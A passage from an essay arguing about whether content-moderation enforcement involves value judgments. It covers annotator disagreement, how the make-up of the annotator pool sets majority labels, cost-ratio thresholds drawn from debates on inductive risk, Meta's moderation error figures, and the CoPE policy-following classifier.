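The parties agreed much less about how much to remove. Democrats were usually 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to act, and the largest gap, 24.9 points, was over removing dehumanizing speech. This fits Appel and colleagues' results fairly well. Democrats and Republicans rank hate speech in roughly the same order of seriousness, but Democrats have a lower threshold for removing it.

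When groups rank posts in the same order but draw the line at different points, a policy team can settle the disagreement by choosing a cut-off and illustrating it with examples. Groups that rank posts in different orders are harder to deal with, because no single cut-off reproduces both groups' judgments. Sap and colleagues found this pattern when some annotators were more lenient toward anti-Black language and harsher toward African American English. Solomon and colleagues could easily have missed it, because they set the severity of the posts themselves. Their experiment shows that Democrats and Republicans would both treat dehumanizing posts as worse than rude ones, but not that they would agree on whether the locust post is dehumanizing.

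### Working moderators

Nearly all of this evidence comes from survey participants and crowd workers, and there is much less data on people who actually moderate. When Koshy, Choi and colleagues wrote *Venire* (2024), they knew of only two studies that had directly measured how often moderators disagree. In both, moderators of large Reddit forums reviewed comments from those forums. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 23 percent of 222 comments in one study, with a kappa of 0.46, and on 13 percent of 134 comments in the other. (*Venire* gives the lower figure as 16 percent elsewhere.) Disagreement rose to 28 and 26 percent when the researchers compared moderators' answers with what had actually happened to the comments.

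*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a far larger record of 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities (subreddits). It calls a case disputed when two or more moderators, human or automated, took conflicting actions on it. Disputed cases made up 13.5 percent of the actions.

This figure includes disputes between bots and people, so it doesn't measure how often people disagree with each other. Alipour and colleagues say in one place that 46 percent of disputes involved a bot and in another that bots produced 87 percent. Whichever is correct, a common pattern was that a keyword filter removed a comment and a person restored it. One filter for transgender topics removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched the letters "tren". This was plainly an error, and moderators could have corrected it whatever their values.

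Most potential disagreements are also missing from the logs. The 4.3 million actions covered 3.7 million comments, so at least four in five comments received only one action, and there is no record of whether a second moderator would have agreed with it.

Final decisions seem harder to predict when people disagree with each other than when they correct bots. Alipour and colleagues gave several language models each community's rules and asked them to predict the final decision. The best model scored 0.59 out of 1 when people had corrected bots, but about 0.51, little better than guessing, when people had disagreed with each other. Trolling and "brigading" (users from one community disrupting another), which both depend on what users intend, were more common among disputed cases than undisputed ones. Disputes about formatting and links were rare, as expected for rules that a program could check.

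When one human moderator reversed another, the moderator who made the reversal had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones. But they treat the last action as the correct one, and senior moderators may have the last word because of their rank, so we can't tell from the logs whether their reversals reflect better judgment or greater authority.

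All these moderators were volunteers, many of them in political communities that had chosen to publish their logs. The figures don't cover the paid contractors who review posts for large companies. Contractors have stricter instructions, which should increase agreement, but they also have less time and usually know less about the community. The evidence does not show which of these differences affects agreement more.

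### How the pool decides the label

When the annotators have finished, someone has to turn their answers into a label. The usual method is a majority vote, which sounds neutral but depends on who votes. Suppose that 40 percent of the town's residents and 80 percent of pilgrims think the locust post violates the policy. In a pool of 80 percent residents and 20 percent pilgrims, the share who see a violation is

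0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%,

so the majority label is "allowed". In a pool with equal numbers of each, the share is 60 percent and the label becomes "violation". The post and the policy are the same, and nobody has changed their mind. The label flips when pilgrims make up a quarter of the pool.

Companies rarely ask everyone in the pool. If three random annotators vote on each post, the result also depends on luck.

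| Pilgrims in the pool | Share who see a violation | Label if everyone votes | Chance that three random annotators produce "violation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | Allowed | 47% |
| 25% | 50% | Tie | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | Violation | 65% |

If the policy team doesn't choose the mix of annotators in advance, whoever recruits them does, perhaps by hiring the people who are cheapest or quickest to sign up. The resulting label then favors one side in a dispute that the rule-writers may not know exists.

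Chen and Lee simulated this on a large scale with teams of 20 drawn from their crowd workers. For each comment, one randomly chosen team member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. They then measured how much of the toxicity perceived by each group had disappeared. As the share of men on the team rose from 10 to 90 percent, the reduction for women fell from 22.5 to 12 percent. Women saw a larger reduction than men (17.5 against 14.9 percent) when teams matched the American population, but a smaller one (12.1 against 15.0 percent) when teams matched the gender, age and education of Reddit's moderators.

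Proportional representation did not help every group equally. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users saw a smaller reduction than others until they made up about 40 percent of the team, far above their share of the population. When Chen and Lee had five people vote on each comment, that threshold rose to about 70 percent. A minority that makes up a small part of every panel usually loses the vote, even if its share of the panel matches its share of the population. The voting results are less certain than the others because most respondents had not rated most comments, so Chen and Lee had to estimate many of the votes.

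Chen and Lee describe these reductions as "protection", but their simulation counts only the benefits of removing posts, not what people lose when their own posts are removed. A team that deleted everything would therefore score 100 percent for every group. Sap and colleagues' results suggest that the losses from removal also fall unevenly.

### What a majority label hides

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied how training on majority labels affects a classifier. They used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts that three crowd workers each labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. In the test set, they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 405 of 950 disputed posts (42.6 percent).

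Muhumuza and colleagues argue that these annotators had different thresholds for hate. They cite the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. Among pairs who disagreed about such a post, 58 percent had selections that overlapped by more than half, and some highlighted exactly the same words. This makes carelessness less likely. But two people can both highlight "swarm" when one reads it as contempt and the other as a remark about crowds, so overlap doesn't rule out ambiguity. The researchers acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate differing thresholds from noise. The middle label attracted the most disagreement, which is unsurprising because it borders on both of the others.

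A classifier trained on the majority labels matched them on 80 percent of the posts where annotators had agreed and 58 percent of the posts where they had disagreed. The lower figure may reflect chance in the labels rather than a flaw in the classifier. If 48 percent of a pool of annotators consider a post a violation, the majority of three chosen at random will label it a violation 47 percent of the time, so even a model given everyone's opinion could match only 53 percent of such labels.

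The classifier's confidence is a bigger problem. When it mislabeled posts on the border between hate and offense, it gave the wrong label an average probability of 0.71. Training on majority labels had removed the information that annotators disagreed, so a company looking at the score would have little reason to send these posts for human review.

Sometimes no answer has a majority. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reexamined 627 tweets from *Annotators with Attitudes*. About five or six people had rated each tweet on a five-point scale. The raters were unanimous on 1.9 percent of the tweets, and on 63 percent no rating got more than half the votes. A five-point scale exaggerates disagreement, because a 3 and a 4 count as different answers. But a company that reduces the scale to "violation" and "allowed" has to choose where to divide it, and that choice can determine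 who is in the majority.

### Keeping every label, or choosing a jury

A company could instead keep all the labels. It could record that two of three annotators considered the locust post a violation, and train a classifier to predict that split. Muhumuza and colleagues tried this, and also trained a model with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. Neither was significantly better at matching the majority on the disputed border between hate and offense. But this test rewards a model only for siding with the majority, which makes it a strange way to judge methods meant to preserve minority views. The separate-output model was less confident in its mistakes there, with an average probability of 0.495, which could help a company identify posts for human review.

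Keeping every label records the disagreement without settling it. Even if a classifier correctly predicts a 48 percent chance that an annotator will object to a post, the platform must still decide whether to remove it.

Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning in 2022. As Koshy and colleagues describe it, a model learns to predict how each annotator in the training data would label a new post, and the person running the system chooses whose predicted labels to count. The town's forum could ask for a jury of six residents and six pilgrims. This makes the choice of pool explicit and lets rule-writers make it before any post arrives, which fits the moderate form of the separation claim.

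However, the jurors are only predictions of how past annotators, such as a pilgrim who labeled insults last year, would judge a post they have not read. Koshy and colleagues also note that adding annotators' demographics improved the predictions very little once the model knew each annotator's identity, which agrees with what Chance and colleagues found about reclaimed slurs. Choosing six pilgrims doesn't establish what pilgrims as a group think, because the result may depend on which six are chosen.

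Koshy and colleagues' system, Venire, uses predictions only to decide which cases need several real moderators. In simulations with one large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. With a real subreddit's rule against being "rude or hostile to other users", the system had to send 60 percent. A panel makes the outcome depend less on which moderator opens the post, but does not change the range of opinions among moderators.

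Users may not trust any of these methods. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) reports that some users assumed expert panels had a liberal bias and expected juries of ordinary users to tolerate more harmful content.

### The case for imposing one standard

A company can reply that it never agreed to represent its annotators' views. It wrote a policy so that people who disagree could share a service, and an annotator who would prefer a different policy should still apply the company's, just as a referee who dislikes the offside rule should still enforce it. On this view, rule-writers can take advice from annotators, but the labels should follow the policy as written.

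The strongest reason for this position is that no decision will satisfy everyone. In *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022), a study of misleading articles, the majorities in favor of removing an article were almost always slim, and only one exceeded 70 percent. The study concludes that platforms will have to manage disagreement rather than prevent it. A company can't avoid taking sides by waiting for consensus, because leaving an article up overrules the people who want it removed.

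A single standard also spares users a common grievance. Koshy and colleagues point out that people feel singled out when their posts are removed while similar ones stay up. A vote among annotators is not clearly more democratic than a decision by the company, since users chose neither. Users can at least read the company's policy and complain about it. Those who dislike it can sometimes go elsewhere, as Reddit's users do when they choose among communities with different rules, but leaving is harder for someone whose friends or customers all use the same service.

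These arguments justify only a standard that someone with authority has chosen. If the label on the locust post depends on which three annotators saw it, the company has not imposed its standard. To rely on these arguments, the company has to find the posts that people disagree about even after reading the guidelines, decide how to label them itself, and add those decisions to the policy. A company with the right to choose a standard can still choose a bad one, so it should also check whom its standard leaves exposed to abuse.

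The main obstacle is volume. Facebook deleted 66,000 posts a week in 2017. If its reviewers had disagreed about those posts as often as Reddit's moderators did in the two small studies, between about 8,600 and 15,200 posts a week would have needed a decision. A policy team could not consider each one, so it would have to rule on types of cases, such as complaints about crowds that compare people to insects, and rely on reviewers to recognize which posts belong to each type.

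## Error rates and the decision to act on a probability

The fourth premise of the separation claim is that acting on a finding needs no further value choice. Suppose the policy team has ruled on complaints that compare crowds to insects, the annotators have applied the ruling consistently, and a classifier trained on their labels gives the locust post a 0.7 probability of violating the policy. The service must still decide whether to remove the post, and the probability alone doesn't settle that. Philosophers of science argued about the same step in the 1950s, when they debated whether scientists can draw a conclusion from evidence without deciding how bad an error would be.

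### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner focused on this decision because no scientist can avoid it, and he thought it proved little that scientists choose which problems to study or bring their prejudices into the laboratory. Someone checking whether a drug contains a lethal dose of poison should demand more evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in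 that form.

The chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is now called inductive risk. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* traces the term to the philosopher Carl Hempel.

Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests give a certain probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A physician wants to inoculate children with it, and a veterinarian wants to inoculate pet monkeys. The probability might be high enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" suits both. The scientist should report the probability and let each of them decide.

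Jeffrey's reply only moves the value judgment to whoever acts on the probability. The physician still has to weigh the risk of infecting a child against the risk of leaving the child unprotected. In moderation, the classifier corresponds to the scientist and the policy team to the physician. This model is attractive, and it gives a company a good reason to keep the score instead of converting it to a label, since the same 0.7 may justify a warning on a post but not the suspension of its author. But enforcement includes the action, so Jeffrey and Rudner agree on the point that matters for the fourth premise.

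Rudner had anticipated the reply and argued that reporting a probability of 0.7 means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.7, which takes another decision about whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered Rudner's argument one of the strongest objections to his view.

Rudner's rejoinder is not logically decisive, because people can express a degree of confidence without first accepting a theory about it, but it is stronger in practice. An engineer who passes on 0.7 as the probability of a violation relies on the claims that the reference labels are right, that the test posts resemble today's posts, and that about seven in ten posts with this score break the rule. The engineer can keep checking these claims for a long time but has to stop at some point.

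In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion by broadening his assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results. The form also matters in content moderation, because if a reviewer's screen shows only "low", "medium" or "high", someone has already decided that a probability of, say, 0.7 counts as high.

### From two costs to a threshold

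Jeffrey illustrated rational choice with a person deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. The skater lists the possible outcomes of each option, assigns each outcome a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. The same method can be used to decide whether to remove a post. Let *C*<sub>wrong</sub> be the loss from a wrong removal and *C*<sub>missed</sub> the loss from a missed violation, and suppose correct decisions cause no loss.

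| | The post violates the policy | The policy allows the post |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 0 | *C*<sub>wrong</sub> |
| Leave it up | *C*<sub>missed</sub> | 0 |

If the probability of a violation is *p*, removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>wrong</sub>, and leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>missed</sub>. Removal is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>wrong</sub> < *p* × *C*<sub>missed</sub>.

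Adding *p* × *C*<sub>wrong</sub> to both sides gives *C*<sub>wrong</sub> < *p* × (*C*<sub>wrong</sub> + *C*<sub>missed</sub>), so the service should act when

*p* > *C*<sub>wrong</sub> ÷ (*C*<sub>wrong</sub> + *C*<sub>missed</sub>).

Only the ratio between the harms of the two errors matters, so nobody has to measure either harm in money or suffering. The table applies the formula to a post with a 0.6 probability of violating the policy, with the harm of the less serious error set to 1.

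| Relative cost of the errors | Threshold | Expected cost of removing | Expected cost of leaving up | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed violation is four times as bad | 0.2 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | Remove |
| The errors are equally bad | 0.5 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | Remove |
| A wrong removal is four times as bad | 0.8 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | Leave up |

The post, the policy and the classifier are the same in every row. Two services could use the same rules and software and still allow different posts, because one gives more weight to the risk of silencing people and the other to the risk of exposing them to abuse.

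The formula also shows how a given threshold weighs the two errors. A threshold *t* makes sense only if a wrong removal is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) times as bad as a missed violation. A service that acts above 0.6 treats wrong removals as one and a half times as bad, and one that acts above 0.9 treats them as nine times as bad. A company can set these weights without noticing, as Simon's recreation official did. Douglas observes that scientists usually take their standard of statistical significance from the tradition of their field or from a software package. Similarly, an engineer who leaves a classifier's threshold at a default of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad.

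Human review adds a third option. Suppose a service assigns a loss of 4 to a wrong removal, 1 to a missed violation and 0.3 to having a person check a post. If the reviewers are always right, the service should leave up posts whose probability of being a violation is below 0.3, remove those above 0.925 and send the rest to a reviewer. Larger services use bands like these, and to set them someone has to compare a reviewer's time with the harm of deleting an innocent person's post.

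The calculation assumes that the company wants the lowest total cost, so that harm to one person can offset harm to another. Jeffrey discusses a rival rule, minimax, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the service applied minimax to each post separately, it would remove everything if missed violations were the worse error and nothing if wrong removals were, regardless of the classifier's output. Jeffrey calls minimax "the counsel of extreme conservatism", though he thinks such caution is sometimes wise. Choosing between the two rules is a value judgment that the policy team could make before any post arrived.

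### Choosing which mistakes to make

In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content. If 1 percent of those decisions were wrong, the company would have made over a million mistakes in three months. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) argues that at this scale people should ask what error rates are reasonable and "which kinds of errors should be preferred", rather than whether a platform got each post right.

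Douek's main example is a rule that is easy to understand. In March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people from profiting from the pandemic. Within weeks, its software was blocking volunteers who sewed masks for medical workers, while scammers' advertisements still got through. A stricter setting would have stopped more scammers but also more volunteers. Douek reports that platforms knowingly accepted more errors than usual during the pandemic because they thought moderating too little would do more harm than moderating badly.

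She also points out that removal is only one possible response. Jeffrey remarked that a skater cannot "arrange to fall in only part way" if the ice breaks, but a service can take partial measures, such as showing a post to fewer people, attaching a warning or stopping the author from earning money from it. Each response needs its own threshold, as with the cut-offs for image matching.

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters took down too much and would now "require much higher confidence before taking down content". Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes him calling this a trade-off and accepting that Meta would "catch less bad stuff". Meta would also look proactively only for illegal content and severe violations, and rely on user reports for the rest. Truth on the Market (2025) describes the choice as whether to err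 on the side of too much speech or too little.

A company can raise a threshold without changing its values. If posts that a classifier scored at 0.8 turned out to be violations only 60 percent of the time, a company with unchanged priorities should raise the threshold to correct for the classifier's overconfidence. Zuckerberg's complaint that filters made mistakes fits this explanation, but he would not have needed to discuss trade-offs if the change were only a correction.

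According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes and partly to people sharing more of it. Bullying and harassment also rose slightly, after a spike in March, while the prevalence of most other violations stayed about the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that mistakes in the United States had by then fallen by more than 75 percent. Violent content on Facebook had increased again, which Meta attributed only to its own changes, and it then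 took steps to offset them.

These figures fit the trade-off Zuckerberg described and suggest that the increase in missed violations was fairly small. They do not isolate the effect of the threshold, because Meta also switched off some systems, gave others more information and added layers of review. Better information can reduce both kinds of error at once. Halving the number of mistakes also does not necessarily mean that each removal became more reliable, because Meta was removing less content overall. A service that makes half as many removals at the same error rate also makes half as many mistakes.

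Wrongful removals and missed violations may also harm different people. The digital rights group EFF welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation makes mistakes and mentioned reports that these included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. A single ratio of the two harms does not show whether the same people keep losing their posts.

In late 2025 Meta began publishing its precision, the share of removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90 percent for Facebook and more than 87 percent for Instagram. Precision does not count violating posts that were left up, so a company could raise it by removing only the most blatant posts. It is also an average, which can conceal a group of removals that were mostly wrong. Suppose a service removes 900 posts that each have a 0.95 probability of violating the policy and 100 posts that each have a 0.45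 probability. It can expect 855 + 45 = 900 correct removals out of 1,000, a precision of 90 percent, even though it can expect 55 of the 100 posts in the second group to be innocent. The threshold for removal determines whether that second group is removed, and the published figure does not reveal where the threshold is set.

### Risks taken before anyone sees a score

Both of Meta's measures depend on people labeling samples of content. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may check a removed post, with a third breaking the tie if they disagree. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and of violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributed the rise in this measure of its errors largely to better reviewer training, which had changed how reviewers labeled the samples.

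Douglas describes the same problem in cancer research. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Regulators relied heavily on the study, and pathologists later re-examined the same liver slides twice, once for the American environmental regulator and once for the paper industry. The number of tumors changed each time. In the last review, seven experts using new standards still could not agree, so they voted and reported a "consensus" whenever at least four gave the same answer. Maine relaxed its rules afterwards.

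A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but make dioxins look safer than they are. One who calls them all cancerous will protect the public better but may burden industry with needless rules. Hiding which rats had received dioxins would not fully solve this, because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver. Douglas concludes that scientists have to weigh any harm they can foresee from a mistake, even when deciding what the data are. This is also her answer to Jeffrey, because regulators who receive only a table of tumors cannot allow for the risks that pathologists took.

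In her view, values can affect how much evidence is enough, but they are not evidence. Wanting dioxins to be safe gives a pathologist no more reason to think they are. Likewise, an annotator may hesitate to call a doubtful post a violation because the label could hurt someone, but not because the annotator dislikes pilgrims.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggested that people who judge violations may be reluctant to accuse anyone wrongly. That reluctance can undermine a carefully chosen threshold. Suppose every annotator calls a post a violation only when at least 80 percent sure, and all of them are about 70 percent sure that the locust post is one. They all label it "allowed", and a classifier trained to predict their labels gives posts like it a score near zero. A policy team that thinks missed violations are four times as bad as wrongful removals sets its threshold at 0.2, expecting to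 catch such posts. The locust post stays up because the annotators had already applied a threshold of 0.8, which the team cannot detect from the score.

Jeffrey's advice works better here than at the end of the process. The company could ask annotators how likely they think a violation is, and train the classifier on their answers. People are often poor judges of their own certainty, but the team would at least find out that the annotators had doubts.

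### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Even with perfect labels, the score depends partly on chance. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained one language model 40 times on the same data to recognize toxic text. They changed only the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the part of the model that assigns the label. After discarding the versions that performed worse than an existing model, they had 35 of nearly equal accuracy. They then trained a second model 20 times in the same way and kept 16 versions.

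| | First model (35 versions) | Second model (16 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which at least two versions disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The researchers' comparison to a judge who flips a coin in a third of all cases overstates the disagreement. One dissenting version is enough to count a text as disputed, so the figure in the first row can only grow as researchers add versions. By their own estimate, a typical disputed text divided the versions of the first model 86 to 14. A company uses one version, and swapping it for another would change about one decision in twelve. That is less than the disagreement between human moderators in the two small Reddit studies, although the tasks were different. The researchers also chose deliberately difficult test collections, so ordinary posts would probably cause fewer conflicts.

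The versions sometimes disagreed even on texts that human annotators had labeled unanimously, so chance affected more than the cases people found doubtful. The rate of disagreement also varied by subject. Versions of the first model disagreed on about 35 percent of texts attacking LGBTQ people, compared with about 30 percent of texts attacking women or men.

A random seed has no values, so chance, not anyone's opinion, fills this gap in the written policy. That may reassure supporters of the separation claim, but probably not the person whose post is removed. Gomez and colleagues insist that a wrongful removal is no less harmful just because the same model avoided an error elsewhere. Their view is hard to reconcile with the cost formula, which counts such exchanges as even, and is in tension with Douek's focus on the system as a whole. Both sides have some merit. A company cannot avoid all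 errors, but it can keep a random seed from determining some of them by training several versions of the model and taking a majority vote. If it knows this and decides that the extra computing is not worth the money, it has made a value judgment about the users affected.

Equally accurate classifiers can also differ systematically in the kinds of mistakes they make. Suppose two classifiers each make 100 mistakes in 1,000 posts. The first makes 80 wrong removals and misses 20 violations, and the second makes 20 wrong removals and misses 80 violations. If a service's policy team considers a wrong removal four times as bad as a missed violation, the first classifier's mistakes have a weighted total of 80 × 4 + 20 = 340, and the second's have a total of 20 × 4 + 80 = 160. An engineer who treats the two as interchangeable because they are equally accurate has assumed that both kinds of error are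 equally bad, whatever the policy team thinks.

### What fits into a number

The fourth premise is false as stated. The policy and the classifier's score don't determine a threshold on their own, and every threshold reflects some view of how bad the two errors are. This does less damage to the moderate conclusion, that enforcement adds no value judgments to those of the rule-writers, because the rule-writers can make this judgment themselves and give it to enforcers as a ratio. They can set different ratios for insults and threats, and for warnings and suspensions. They can also set a cost for human review and decide how many versions of a model must agree before the service acts without human review.

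But they have to know that the choice exists, and engineers can easily treat it as tuning. Rudner warned that scientists who make such decisions unconsciously leave part of their method "scientifically out of control". He proposed being precise about which value judgments an inquiry contains. A policy could do this by stating how much worse it considers one kind of error than another, and users could then argue about those ratios.

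Other choices cannot be expressed as a ratio. A threshold applies to the final score, so changing it cannot undo the distinctions that produced that score. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bending the Rules* that although Facebook's written policy on hate speech has become more rule-like over the years, language models enforce it through vast numbers of tiny rules that escape ordinary oversight, which they call "rules by the millions". If a model has learned to score an insult lower when it sounds like a joke, the policy team can lower the threshold for every post, but the model will still score jokes differently. To change that, the team first has to discover that the model makes this distinction.

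The harm an error does can change faster than the policy. On an ordinary festival day, leaving the locust post up might offend some pilgrims. If someone attacks a group of them, the same words could encourage another attack that night, and missing the violation might be ten times as bad as it was that morning. The team can prepare a second ratio for emergencies, but someone has to decide when an emergency has begun.

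## Applying values one does not hold

An enforcer needs some understanding of what people value to spot contempt in a post or recognize that an emergency has begun. A defender of the separation claim can grant this and reply that understanding a value is different from holding it. A reviewer who thinks the pilgrims deserve the insults they get may still know which ones the policy team would call degrading. If enforcers can reliably judge from the team's point of view, the team can put thick terms in its policy and still be the only one making value judgments.

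### The meat-eater's advice

Joseph Raz described this kind of judgment in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). In one of his examples, a man who eats meat goes to a dinner party with a vegetarian friend and tells her she shouldn't eat a certain dish because it contains meat. He is telling her what she ought to do from a vegetarian's point of view, which he doesn't share. Raz called such remarks detached statements. His other example is a Catholic expert on rabbinical law who advises an Orthodox Jew. Lawyers do something similar when they tell a client what an unjust law requires.

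A detached statement is about what other people's values require, which can differ from what those people believe. Vegetarians may think a cheese is fine because they don't know that it contains rennet from calves' stomachs. A meat-eater who corrects them is right by their standards. Likewise, a reviewer can be right about what a policy requires when the people who wrote it have misjudged a post.

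This works only if the point of view being applied settles the case. Suppose the host serves meat grown from cells in a laboratory. If the friend is a vegetarian because she objects to killing animals, she can probably eat it, but if she objects to eating flesh, she can't. The meat-eater can work this out from her reasons without sharing them. If she has never decided which reason matters more, he can only ask her or decide for her. A reviewer looking at the teenager's post about pilgrims who waddle like ducks may be in the same position, because the team may never have decided how much contempt is too much.

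Detachment can therefore keep a reviewer's values out of questions the team has answered, including some it answered only by implication, but it can't provide answers the team never had.

### What an outsider can learn

Most outsiders understand more than McDowell's, who could not follow the locals' use of "lewd" because he couldn't imagine what bothered them. The philosopher A. W. Moore distinguishes two ways of grasping a thick concept in *Maxims and Thick Ethical Concepts* (2006). People with a disengaged grasp can tell when the concept applies and follow what others say with it, while those with an engaged grasp are also prepared to live by it. Someone who isn't Jewish can understand what would break the Sabbath without feeling any obligation to keep it.

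It is less clear that a language model grasps a concept in either way, since it may only be imitating people who do. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to the ones he receives. People outside think he is fluent. Searle concluded that it is possible to produce the right answers without understanding them.

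The separation claim may survive even if Searle is right, because it requires verdicts that follow the policy and do not depend on the enforcer's values. A system that understands nothing has no opinion of pilgrims to impose. It matters much more whether the imitation holds up in new cases, because a classifier that has only learned which words went with last year's violations will miss a newly invented insult.

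A classifier trained to imitate one community's labels also reproduces that community's outlook, and it may keep doing so for a customer who wants something else. Its developers can test for this by changing the policy while keeping the post the same. The system is judging by the policy if its verdict changes when the new policy requires it to; otherwise, it is applying some standard it picked up in training.

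### Training on contradictions

Chakrabarti and colleagues built this idea into the training of CoPE, a language model with 9 billion parameters that they made by adjusting Google's Gemma 2. CoPE reads a policy and a post, then outputs 1 if the post meets the policy's criteria and 0 if it doesn't. Each training example consists of a policy, a post and a label, and the same post appears repeatedly with policies that contradict each other. The locust post could appear like this:

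| Policy | Label for the locust post |
|---|---|
| Forbids calls for violence against members of a religion | 0 |
| Forbids comparing members of a protected group to animals, and lists religious groups as protected | 1 |
| The same, with religious groups taken off the list | 0 |

A model that had learned to treat insults to pilgrims as bad would mislabel the first and third rows, and one that had learned to treat them as harmless would mislabel the second. Only the policy text predicts all three labels. The developers write that the data "deliberately precludes the internalization of any coherent set of values", so CoPE is an attempt to train a model in detached judgment.

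The method fails if the policies are vague, because the model can then do well by guessing what people usually find offensive. The developers therefore looked for ambiguity with a procedure they call binocular labeling:

1. A person drafts a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. A labeling tool based on GPT-4 labels the same posts under both versions.
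3. Staff examine only the posts that received different labels, decide which label is more faithful to the policy, and revise the wording that caused the trouble.
4. They repeat the process until the two sets of labels match closely enough, then settle the remaining discrepancies themselves.

For each of seven subjects, such as hate speech and self-harm, they started from a moderately strict policy and wrote four variations, some harsher and some more lenient. For some subjects they then made small changes to each version, such as removing one protected group. This produced roughly 15 to 25 policies on a single subject, all applied to the same posts.

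To test the model, they held back some of the posts and some of the policies. They report F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of actual violations that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

For hate speech, that is 2 × 0.89 × 0.93 ÷ (0.89 + 0.93), or 0.91.

| Subject | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% | 87% |
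| Toxic speech | 93% | 87% | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 30% |

Harassment is the obvious exception. Nearly a third of the posts that CoPE flagged as harassment were allowed under the policy, and it missed more than a fifth of the violations. The developers don't know whether inconsistent labels or the difficulty of the subject caused these errors. The evaluative word "harassment" can't be the whole explanation, because "toxic" is a thick term too and CoPE did well on toxic speech.

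These results are good evidence that a small model can learn to follow written distinctions, including ones it has not seen before, but weaker evidence about policies on unfamiliar subjects, because the training and test policies were variations on the same starting policies. On an outside hate speech dataset, CoPE and GPT-4o both had an F1 of 84 percent.

### What the developers decided

CoPE's training involved several choices that do not appear in a customer's policy. The most important was how to decide whether a policy was clear. Chakrabarti and colleagues say their method needs policies on which people reach an F1 of at least 0.9 when one person's labels are scored against another's. But in the procedure they describe, both sets of labels come from the same GPT-4 tool, using two different wordings.

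This comparison can find a phrase that produces different labels when someone rewords it, but not an assumption that affects the labels in the same way under both wordings. If GPT-4 labels the duck post degrading under both, nobody reviews the post, and GPT-4's judgment becomes the reference label. Having people label a random sample of the posts whose labels match would show how often this happens.

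The developers also left out criteria that would require the model to judge whether a claim is true or what its author intended, because a post's text often doesn't contain the necessary information. That reason is fair, and it concerns missing facts rather than hidden values. But the choice excludes many rules that services need. A rule against comparing believers to animals *in order to express contempt* depends on intent, and a rule against falsely accusing pilgrims of blocking an ambulance depends on truth. CoPE's scores don't measure how well it would apply either rule.

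Finally, staff used what the paper calls "expert discretion" to settle hard cases. The separation claim allows this because they had written the policies. But a service that later gives CoPE its own policy took no part in those decisions, and the model may have learned from them how to read a doubtful phrase.

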